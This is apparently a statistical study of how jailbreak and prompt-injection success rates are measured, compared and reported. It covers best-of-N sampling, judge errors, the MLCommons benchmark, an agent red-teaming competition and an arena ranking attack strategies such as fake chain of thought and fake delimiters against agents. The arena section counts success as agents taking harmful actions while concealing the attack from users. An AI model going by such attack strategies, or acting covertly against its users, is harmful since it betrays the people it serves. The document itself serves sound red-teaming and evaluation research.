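When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, λ is 1/9 and the threshold falls to 10%. W has an 18% chance of a true success rate above 35%, so a defender who weighs the errors this way should investigate it. A 5% limit on the false discovery rate would probably keep W off the list, since there is an 82% chance that its true success rate is 35% or lower.

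## Comparing jailbreaks under equal budgets and judges

The health-care tools all start from counts of events and patients. A death within 30 days is the same event at every hospital, so after adjusting for case mix, an analyst mostly has to worry about chance. But a success for one jailbreak technique can be a different event from a success for another, even when sample sizes are equal.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft say that researchers should first define each estimand, the true rate that an ASR estimates. The definition has to state what counts as a success, which population of harmful requests the tested ones represent, what the attacker knows and may use, and how several attempts at one request combine into a single result. These must match across the ASRs being compared. Comparing ASRs that combine attempts differently is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with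 three-year survival on another.

### One attempt against 392

The paper's main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, while the older GCG had 0.31. For each request, Generation Exploitation collected 8 responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 in total, and a scoring model chose which one to send to the judge. GCG collected only one response per request. The 0.89 is therefore roughly an estimate of ASR@392, and the 0.31 of ASR@1.

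If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten, 39.5% for 50, 63.4% for 100 and 98.1% for 392. A jailbreak that fails 99 times out of 100 could therefore have a nearly perfect ASR under the rules used for Generation Exploitation.

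Generation Exploitation may still be the better technique, but the published figures don't show whether it is. GCG produces 500 versions of its attack for each request, and Huang and colleagues tested only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that testing 392 of them would have been a fairer comparison.

They also tested how often repeated attempts succeed without any jailbreak. They took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best jailbreak on this model, with about 50 attempts per request, and less than 60% for most of the others. They had reported only 31% for unaltered requests, but they had tried each of those once.

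The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the two judges to agree on most responses. They also used a setting that makes the model's responses unusually random. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were also fairly harmless. Of the ten about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break the relevant usage policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline. Even so, the result is a strong reason for anyone who gives a jailbreak 50 attempts to give the unaltered request 50 too.

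### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Giving every technique the same number of attempts can make comparisons fairer. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven jailbreaks. They set a budget of target calls, which limits how many responses an attack may collect from the target model for each request. Refusals count toward the budget, as do responses collected while an attack warms up. For most techniques, they then calculated the ASR at every budget from 1 to 100 calls.

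On 200 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the TAP technique had an attack success rate of 60.5% with five target calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N, which relies on making many attempts. With 100 calls, best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. If we treat the two samples as independent, TAP's lead at five calls is about 3.5 standard errors and best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is about 1.9. On their own, these figures are stronger evidence that best-of-N caught up with TAP than that it overtook it.

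The changes are easier to see in the averages over five target models, on a different set of 100 requests. The table gives five of the eight techniques that He and colleagues ranked this way:

| Technique | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 97.8% (1st) | 99.4% (1st) |
| TAP | 16.4% (2nd) | 36.4% (2nd) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 71.6% (4th) |
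| Best-of-N | 9.2% (3rd) | 27.2% (4th) | 59.6% (tied 2nd) | 78.6% (2nd) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% (6th) | 24.4% (6th) | 55.0% (4th) | 77.2% (3rd) |
| PAIR | 0.8% (8th) | 29.8% (3rd) | 43.0% (6th) | 54.4% (6th) |

ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget, but PAIR could rank last, third or sixth depending on the budget. Rankings also depend on the target model. On the first set of requests, with 100 calls, TAP beat best-of-N by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o but lost by 22.5% to 71.0% on gpt-oss-120b.

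The right budget depends on the attacker being modeled. A small one suits an attacker whose account the provider will soon suspend, while a large one suits an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts. Techniques that make the same number of target calls can still differ in total computation, because some also call a helper model to prepare their attacks. To reach an ASR of 60% on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and about 17 helper calls per request, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and about seven helper calls. He and colleagues count the two kinds of call separately, which seems better than adding them up, since a provider can see and block only the target calls.

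*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a much larger reversal on the model Vicuna. A technique called rewriting, which could collect up to 25 responses per request, had an ASR of 64%, while DeepInception, which got one response, had 32%. With up to five responses each, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The researchers also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

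Many techniques also have their own settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an ASR from one configuration is incomplete without the spread of results over the others. Picking the best configuration can also exaggerate a technique's strength. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which researchers tested a technique's templates on a set of requests, chose the template with the highest ASR, and published its ASR on those same requests. That rate is probably too high, for the same reason that the winner's rate in any ranking is.

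### Why two techniques with the same average can diverge

A technique's average success rate on a single attempt isn't enough to predict its success rate after many. Suppose technique A succeeds 10% of the time on every request, while technique B always succeeds on one request in ten and never on the others. Both have an ASR@1 of 10%. With 50 independent attempts per request, A's ASR rises to 99.5%, while B's stays at 10%.

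Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the settings of Llama 2 13B Chat. Its ASR@1 on unaltered requests stayed near 20% under most settings, but its ASR@49 rose as the responses became more random. The extra randomness lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

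Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a hierarchical model. In the hospital models the units were hospitals. Here the units are the requests, and their success rates for a given technique, target model and judge come from one beta distribution. After many attempts N, the model implies that

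share of requests with no success yet ≈ c × N⁻ᵃ

where c and a depend on the shape of the distribution. A larger a means that the remaining requests give way faster. If two techniques both have an ASR@10 of 50%, but one has an a of 0.4 and the other 0.1, their predicted ASR@1000 is 92% and 68%.

The researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000 for three jailbreaks, two target models and two judges. Their predictions missed by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with k = 1,000, missed by 12.0 points, and its predictions tended to be too low. If a request has no successes in 100 attempts, the simpler method predicts a 0% chance of success in 1,000. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance of at least one in 1,000.

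Feng and colleagues also found a reversal. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, text augmentation led 92.6% to 75.2%. Feng and colleagues' model assumes that attempts at a request are independent, so it suits these techniques better than TAP or PAIR, which use earlier responses to choose the next attempt.

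### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Equal budgets don't help if the judge treats the techniques differently. Suppose that a share α of the responses are real successes. The judge recognises some of them, and this share is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly counts some of the failures as successes, and this share is its false positive rate (FPR). On average, the measured rate is therefore

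ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It makes different mistakes, however:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

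System B looks much easier to attack, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. More data would make this mistake more convincing. With 1,000 trials each, the gap of 14 percentage points is more than six standard errors, which would pass even the Bonferroni threshold of 3.8 for 351 pairs. The same mistake can occur when two techniques are tested on one system, if one of them produces responses that the judge misclassifies more often.

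Someone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems, but it also divides the sampling error by TPR − FPR. With a difference of 0.6, the standard error becomes 1.67 times as large, before allowing for uncertainty about the error rates. To estimate those rates, people have to label a sample of responses for each technique and system, including responses that the judge marked as failures.

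### Three judges and eight techniques

The Oldenburg researchers tested eight techniques on 50 requests and three models, which makes 150 cases per technique. They used three judging procedures. One counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another uses a classifier trained on human preferences. In the last, the model Qwen3 checks whether a response refuses, and rates how specific and convincing it is. The table gives the share of the 150 cases that each procedure counted as successes:

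| Technique | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | **96.0%** | **62.7%** | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | **52.7%** |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

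Low-resource languages come first under two procedures, with 144 and 94 successes, and last under the third, with 4. The classifier counts fewer successes than Qwen3 for DeepInception but many more for low-resource languages, so the procedures differ in more than strictness. Sampling error can't explain gaps this large, and neither shrinkage nor wider intervals would remove them.

The table doesn't establish which procedure is right. The researchers had not validated the Qwen3 judge and had used Qwen3 to help build two of the attacks, PAIR and persuasive prompts. They ran the full experiment only once and claimed no statistical significance. The techniques also had different budgets, and the procedures differed in how they selected among several responses to the same request.

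For low-resource languages, though, the high figures are clearly wrong. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were just translations.

### False successes pile up over many attempts

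Judge error and unequal budgets make each other worse. The Oldenburg paper points out that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, a technique that never works will still appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts. After 392 attempts, it would be 98.1%. This is the earlier calculation with the judge's error rate in place of p. A judge accurate enough for single responses may therefore be useless for ASR@k.

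In the Oldenburg experiment, researchers sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The success rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. A researcher read the responses and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, which suggests that repeated attempts do produce real successes and that a weak judge can double their number.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for more than 6,000 responses from five attacks on four models. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest ASR according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that were real. Best-of-N made as many as 10,000 attempts per request in this study, so even a rare judging error had many chances to occur.

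The title refers to the judges' accuracy, which was only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The sample probably makes the judges look worse than they usually are, because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. For the same reason, the study can't show how many real successes that judge missed, and multiplying an ASR by precision can only lower it. The study is still good evidence that a judge's errors vary by technique and target model, so a single accuracy figure can't correct a whole ranking.

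### Requests and attempts are different sample sizes

A red team that makes 1,000 attempts could try 1,000 requests once each or ten requests 100 times each. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two sources of error involved. The data variance, D, is how much the true success rate differs from one request to another. The prediction variance, P, is how much repeated attempts at the same request vary, averaged over requests. With m requests and K attempts at each, the average success rate of an attempt has a standard error of

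√( D/m + P/(mK) )

More attempts per request reduce only the second term. Suppose the average success rate is 20%, so the total variance of one attempt is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and that half of this comes from differences between requests. D and P are then both 0.08:

| Requests | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.0 points |
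| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Making a hundred times as many attempts at the same ten requests adds little information. The 1,000 attempts in the second row give about as much information as one attempt at each of 20 different requests.

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that comes from differences between requests, which is 50% here. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values between 0.59 and 0.95 for models on a programming benchmark. At 0.95, even unlimited repetition would remove only 5% of the variance. The values for jailbreaks may differ, but a red team could estimate them from its own logs.

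This matters only if the red team wants to draw conclusions about requests it hasn't tested. If it cares only about those ten requests, D is not an error, and 100 attempts at each are very informative. The right sample size depends on what the team wants to estimate.

Shrinkage, rank intervals, funnel plots and corrections for multiple comparisons account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of independent trials. For conclusions about jailbreaks in general, the relevant number is mostly the number of requests, and all four methods give wrong results if the analyst enters the total number of attempts instead. In the running example of shrinkage, where the true rates of techniques have a standard deviation of 10 points, 1,000 independent trials give a technique's own rate a weight of 0.98. If the 1,000 trials come from only ten requests, the weight should be about 0.55.

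The sample size for ASR@k is the number of requests, because the k attempts on each request are part of the metric's definition. The Oldenburg experiment with unaltered requests produced 5,000 responses, but its ASR of 50% under Qwen3 is 25 successes in 50 requests. The Wilson interval is 36.6% to 63.4%, the same as for 25 successes in 50 single attempts. Raising k changes what the rate estimates and usually doesn't make the estimate much more precise.

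None of the four tools can make an ASR@392 comparable with an ASR@1. Shrinking 0.89 and 0.31 towards their average would pull both towards a number that isn't the success rate of anything. The remedy is to keep a record of every attempt. If a request had c successes in n independent attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

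where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With three successes in 100 attempts, for example, it is 27.3% for k = 10. Averaging over requests gives the ASR@k for any k up to n, so an analyst can put techniques with different budgets on the same footing. For a larger k, the analyst needs a model such as the one by Feng and colleagues.

He and colleagues checked how much their curves depended on the choice of requests. They drew 2,000 random samples from their requests, with replacement, and recalculated every curve for each sample. The broad patterns held, although the intervals for some techniques overlapped. The intervals don't cover variation from rerunning the attacks or disagreement between judges.

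Only human labels can correct a judge's errors, and small samples are easier to label. A person can read all the responses for a technique with ten trials, but a technique with 100,000 trials needs an automated judge and a separate estimate of how often that judge is wrong.

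## What MLCommons and AI developers report

The studies in the last section were designed to compare techniques, but industry benchmarks and AI developers mostly use jailbreaks to compare models. They often combine many techniques into one success rate, so even their very large samples can reveal little about any single technique.

### How MLCommons chose its models, requests and attacks

MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI systems. For its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, Maple and colleagues chose the most downloaded suitable models from one hosting company's catalogue, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. They selected ten, but changes to the catalogue left eight: three with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger.

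The harmful requests came from a public set of about 12,000. The researchers first sent these to 12 models and kept only the requests that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then favoured requests that most models had handled safely. From these, two reviewers picked 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, 264 in total. Models usually refuse these requests but can answer them, which leaves room for jailbreaks to increase unsafe responses. Because the requests were selected this way, the results don't estimate a success rate for harmful requests in general.

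MLCommons took its twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and outside submissions, with at least one from each of the eight categories in its taxonomy. The researchers chose the settings for each attack by trying several on about 15 requests not used in the final test and keeping those with the highest attack success rate. Using separate requests avoids inflating the final rates. However, one of the three models used for this step, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight in the benchmark, and the researchers warn that its results may look worse than they should.

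### The resilience gap and the category results

The benchmark's main measure compares each model with itself:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Across all models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The results don't show whether these three models recognised the jailbreaks and refused, whether they failed to understand the disguised requests, or whether the judge failed to understand disguised answers.

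Role-play and templates had the highest reported success rate, at 35.7%, followed by wrappers and schemas at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and two kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. The low rate for encoding may only mean that some models were too weak to decode the request. MLCommons withheld the result for the eighth category, content framing and deception, because it found a fault in how the judge handled that attack.

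The paper states these category rates without intervals or trial counts. If every attack had covered all 264 requests and all eight models, each attack would have 2,112 responses, and so would each kind of harm across the eleven remaining attacks. The actual numbers were probably uneven, because the published rate for child sexual exploitation, 14.78%, doesn't correspond to any whole number of responses out of 2,112.

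As a rough check, if the top two categories each had 2,112 independent responses, role-play would lead by 2.0 standard errors. The seven categories form 21 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons requires a lead of about 3.0. Doubling the responses would raise the lead only to 2.8, so it isn't clear which category is stronger. Wrappers, however, lead the four weak categories by at least 14 standard errors. Even if the responses carried only a tenth as much information because they share requests and models, that lead would still be more than 4.

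The small number of attacks adds uncertainty beyond chance in the trials. Eleven attacks cover seven categories, so at least five categories contain only one or two attacks. The 35.7% may be a good estimate for the particular role-play attacks that MLCommons ran, but it is weak evidence about other role-play attacks, however many responses it is based on.

The results for plain requests are easier to check. For each kind of harm, eight models received 24 requests each, giving 192 responses, and all 11 published rates match whole numbers of responses out of 192. The lowest rate, 1.56% for violent crimes, corresponds to three unsafe responses. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 4.5%, even if we treat the 192 responses as independent.

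MLCommons grades models instead of ranking them. It divides each model's unsafe-response rate by that of a reference model and assigns a grade based on the result. For example, a result between 0.5 and 1.5 counts as "Good". This avoids ranking nearly equal models, although chance can still push a model across a grade boundary.

### A judge with impossible error rates

MLCommons checked its automated judge against 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdicts, but one person labelled the rest. The labelled responses included no examples of two attacks that the researchers added later.

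These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A judge with a false positive rate of 37.9% would flag about 37.9% of the responses from a model that never did anything wrong. This judge flagged only 18.65% of the responses under attack. The correction formula from the last section gives

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42

or a true success rate of −42%. The labelled responses were probably much harder to judge than the benchmark's, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. The error rates are a good reason to distrust the judge on difficult responses, but nobody can use them to correct the published results.

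Maple and colleagues say readers shouldn't treat the unsafe-response rates as precise. They hope that comparing every model with the same reference will offset some of the judge's error, but acknowledge that the error may vary between attacks. Some attacks change the format of the answer as well as the request, so judge error could account for part of the large gap between categories.

### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

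In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports roughly 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes against 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios had a target behaviour, such as disclosing another patient's medical records.

Dividing successes by attempts gives an ASR of about 3.4%, but the published rate is 12.7%, because the paper divides by user sessions. A session could presumably include several attempts. By this measure, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat:

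| Target behaviour | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopting conflicting objectives | 7.0% | not tested |

Indirect attacks did better in every category that allows a comparison, so the mix of categories can't explain their lead. The mix of attackers, scenarios and models might explain some of it, since entrants chose what to try. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its rate, according to the paper. By then, entrants had probably learned which attacks worked.

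An automated judge evaluated each submission first, and entrants could appeal its verdict to human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute. Entrants had little reason to appeal a verdict of success, so the appeals probably corrected more false negatives than false positives.

The competition also produced a benchmark that gives success rates at 1, 10 and 100 queries. For each combination of model and behaviour, the organisers selected up to five successful attacks that also passed a stricter automated judge. They then ran these 4,700 attacks on 19 models, including two from outside the competition. The models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one query, and the rate was close to 100% for most models with ten.

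These are ASR@k figures with 44 behaviours in the denominator, so they aren't comparable with the 12.7% per session or the 3.4% per attempt. They also come from attacks that had already succeeded at least once, so they estimate what an attacker with a collection of proven attacks could do. Someone starting from nothing would usually need more attempts. The results at 100 queries are nearly useless for ranking models, because most models are tied near 100%.

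### What system cards add

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In one coding setting, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

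Reporting both the single-attempt and the 200-attempt rate is useful because together they show that some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in 86% of scenarios within ten attempts, but the actual rate was lower than that even after 200.

The sample may also be small, judging by the percentages. If they are shares of scenarios with at least one success, the smallest number of scenarios that produces both 78.6% (11 successes) and 57.1% (8 successes) is 14. The Wilson intervals would then be 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%. The whole benefit of the safeguards would come from three scenarios, even though each scenario was attempted 200 times.

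Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding against Claude Mythos 5, released in June, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this is the rate for a single attempt, attacks could have succeeded within 200 attempts in up to 56% of scenarios. The share would be 56% if all scenarios were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but it could be very small if the successes all came from one or two weak scenarios.

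The cards' summaries are much less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the model Anthropic's most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. The Fable 5.1 card divides its detailed results into coding, computer use and browser use, which helps customers decide where to deploy the model but doesn't rank techniques.

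Both summaries also say that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This kind of result has no success rate, so its strength as evidence depends on how much effort went into the search. Finding nothing in a thousand hours of expert work would be much stronger evidence than finding nothing in ten.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI published robustness figures for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which would be attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. If these are simple proportions, the first must come from at least 6,667 trials, but the second could come from as few as 174. The Wilson interval for the second would be 1.2% to 6.5% with 174 trials and 2.6% to 3.1% with a hundred times as many, and readers can't tell from the decimal places which is closer to the truth.

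### Who reports what

The table shows what was reported alongside the main figures. The last two rows cover only the figures quoted in the press, and the full system cards may contain more.

| Source of the figures | Trial counts | Attempts per request | Intervals | Judge accuracy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | None for attack categories | 1 | None | Both error rates | Grades for models |
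| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Total attempts and successes | 1, 10 and 100 in the benchmark | None | Human appeals, but no error rate | Leaderboards for entrants and models |
| Anthropic on Opus 4.6, quoted by VentureBeat | Attempts, but not scenarios | 1 and 200 | None | None | None |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Sol, quoted by Cross | None | None | None | None | None |

None of these sets of figures is enough to rank techniques fairly. An outside reader would need the number of successes and trials for each attack, which could be anonymous, to shrink MLCommons's rates or calculate rank intervals. They would also need the record for each request to adjust for differences between requests or convert rates to a common number of attempts, and the judge's error rates for each technique to correct for its mistakes.

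### The case for publishing less

Maple and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of ASR, but they keep it because people understand it and can compare it with earlier work. Their own results weaken the second reason. They sometimes couldn't reproduce the published rates for the attacks they used, partly because earlier studies had defined success differently.

The security argument for withholding details is stronger. MLCommons doesn't publish the identity of its attacks, the prompts, the code or each model's results by attack category. Publishing the prompts would help attackers, and developers could train their models to refuse those exact prompts without making them any safer. Detailed results could also show attackers which model is weakest. This is especially worrying for models with public weights, because their developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded. MLCommons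 also notes that it can't take back a published result, so it considered the worst realistic harm from each disclosure.

These reasons justify keeping prompts secret, and perhaps the results for individual models, but not leaving out trial counts. A line such as "role-play attack A, 750 successes in 2,100 trials, all models combined" would give an attacker almost nothing beyond the 35.7% that MLCommons has already published for the category.

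MLCommons has a different reason for not publishing intervals for individual models. It agreed with a member organisation that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error, but it could calculate only the part due to sampling. Such an interval would leave out the judge's mistakes and look too precise. That is a fair reason to withhold the results altogether, as MLCommons did for each model's category results. Once a rate is public, though, an interval for sampling error is better than none, provided it is labelled as covering only that error.

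MLCommons keeps the full records and lets authorised auditors and researchers see them under controlled conditions. One of them could calculate rank intervals for the anonymous attacks and publish them without revealing how any attack works.

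## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's ranking of 27 strategies

Unlike MLCommons and the system cards, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena published a success rate and a trial count for each of 27 attack strategies, so anyone can redo the statistics.

The organisers' March 2026 paper covers 271,588 attempts, 8,648 of them successful, to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user met conditions such as concealing the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

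### How a model sorted the attempts

After the competition, the organisers had Gemini 3 Flash describe the strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. They grouped these by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters, used other model runs to name and condense the clusters, and checked the final list of 27 strategies by hand. They then labelled every attempt with the strategies it used, about four on average. They give no error rate for the labels.

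The table shows eight of the 27 strategies. The other 19 had rates between 3.1% and 4.0%.

| Rank | Strategy | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake chain of thought | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| 2 | Request to disable critical thoughts | 13,494 | 4.1% |
| 4 | Fake syntax and delimiters | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| 14 | Argue valid justification | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| 24 | Command silent execution | 119,485 | 3.0% |
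| 25 | Redefine real words | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| 26 | Multilingual text | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| 27 | Emotional manipulation | 1,152 | 1.6% |

The strategies with the two smallest samples rank in the last two places, and the one with the largest sample ranks exactly in the middle. Chance would produce roughly this pattern, but chance in independent trials can't be the whole explanation, because even the smallest sample has more than a thousand attempts.

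The 27 counts add up to 1,085,988, four times the number of attempts. One successful attempt with four labels therefore raises the rates of four strategies at once. If two strategies have n₁ and n₂ attempts, m attempts carry both labels, and every attempt has the same success rate p, the difference between their observed rates has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) × ( 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ − 2m/(n₁n₂) ) )

The last term accounts for shared attempts, which affect both rates equally and partly cancel out. The top two strategies are 0.2 percentage points apart. The standard error is 0.22 points if they share no attempts and 0.16 if they share half, so first place is uncertain either way. The paper doesn't publish m for any pair, so outsiders can't calculate proper rank intervals.

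Some labels may also mean nearly the same thing. *SoK* (2026), which maps the 27 strategies onto another classification of prompt injections, puts "fake syntax and delimiters" and "fake LLM system prompt" in one entry, while the Arena ranks them fourth and twelfth.

Overlap also hides how much the common strategies differ from the rest. "Argue valid justification" appears in 51% of all attempts, so it pulls the overall rate towards its own. Its 3.5% success rate is only 0.3 points above the overall rate, but 0.6 points above the rate for attempts without this label, which is about 2.9%.

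### Two possible centres for the funnel

The overall success rate, 3.18%, is too low a target for the funnel because successful attempts carry more labels than failed ones. A typical label will therefore have a rate above 3.18% even if no strategy is better than another. Depending on rounding, 21 or 22 of the 27 strategies are above it. Multiplying each strategy's rate by its count gives about 37,200 labels on successful attempts, or 4.3 per success, compared with 4.0 per failure. Longer, more elaborate attacks may work better, or the labelling model may find more to label in successful attempts.

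The average weighted by labels allows for this. It is 37,200 divided by 1,085,988, or 3.43%. The table gives the 99.8% limits around both centres for four strategies:

| Strategy | Attempts | Observed | Limits around 3.18% | Limits around 3.43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1,152 | 1.6% | 1.59 to 4.78% | 1.77 to 5.08% |
| Fake chain of thought | 13,878 | 4.3% | 2.72 to 3.64% | 2.95 to 3.90% |
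| Redefine real words | 34,273 | 1.9% | 2.89 to 3.48% | 3.12 to 3.73% |
| Command silent execution | 119,485 | 3.0% | 3.03 to 3.34% | 3.26 to 3.59% |

When the limits are centred on 3.18%, about 14 strategies are above the upper limit and two are below the lower one. When they are centred on 3.43%, about six are above and five below. "Argue valid justification" is 6.7 standard errors above 3.18% but only 1.5 above 3.43%. The calculations below use 3.43% because it is the better centre for comparing strategies with each other.

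These counts are approximate because the paper rounds the rates to one decimal place. For the largest samples, the rounding error can be as big as the standard error. But rounding can't explain the largest deviations. "Fake syntax and delimiters" is 7.5 standard errors above the centre, "command silent execution" is 8.1 below, and "redefine real words" is 15.5 below. Eleven strategies fall outside the 99.8% limits, while the expected number from chance alone is 0.05.

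### Which strategies still stand out

The spread is clearly too large for the simple funnel, so an analyst would next try the two corrections for overdispersion.

The average squared z-score, φ, is 19.7, but the strategy "redefine real words" contributes 45% of the total. Winsorising the highest and lowest tenths reduces φ to 7.3, so the multiplicative correction widens the funnel by a factor of √7.3, or 2.7. The additive correction gives a τ of 0.24 percentage points.

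| Strategy | Observed | 99.8% limits multiplied by √φ | 99.8% limits with τ² added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.6% | 0 to 7.89% | 1.62 to 5.24% |
| Fake chain of thought | 4.3% | 2.14 to 4.71% | 2.55 to 4.30% |
| Redefine real words | 1.9% | 2.61 to 4.24% | 2.64 to 4.22% |
| Command silent execution | 3.0% | 2.99 to 3.86% | 2.68 to 4.17% |

"Redefine real words" is the only strategy clearly outside both sets of limits. With τ² added, "fake chain of thought" and "emotional manipulation" are almost exactly at a limit. Whether "emotional manipulation" falls inside or outside depends on whether the rounded 1.6% stands for 18 or 19 successes.

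Results from hospital data are similarly unstable. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, three methods together flagged three of 41 British heart surgery hospitals, but agreed on only one.

Shrinkage with the same τ changes the bottom of the ranking. "Emotional manipulation" rises from 1.6% to 3.1% because its own 1,152 attempts get a weight of only 0.16. "Redefine real words" takes last place with 2.1%, and "fake chain of thought" stays first with 4.0%.

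### Fifty people made most of the attempts

The 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each. Attempts by one person are likely to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of attempts by different people.

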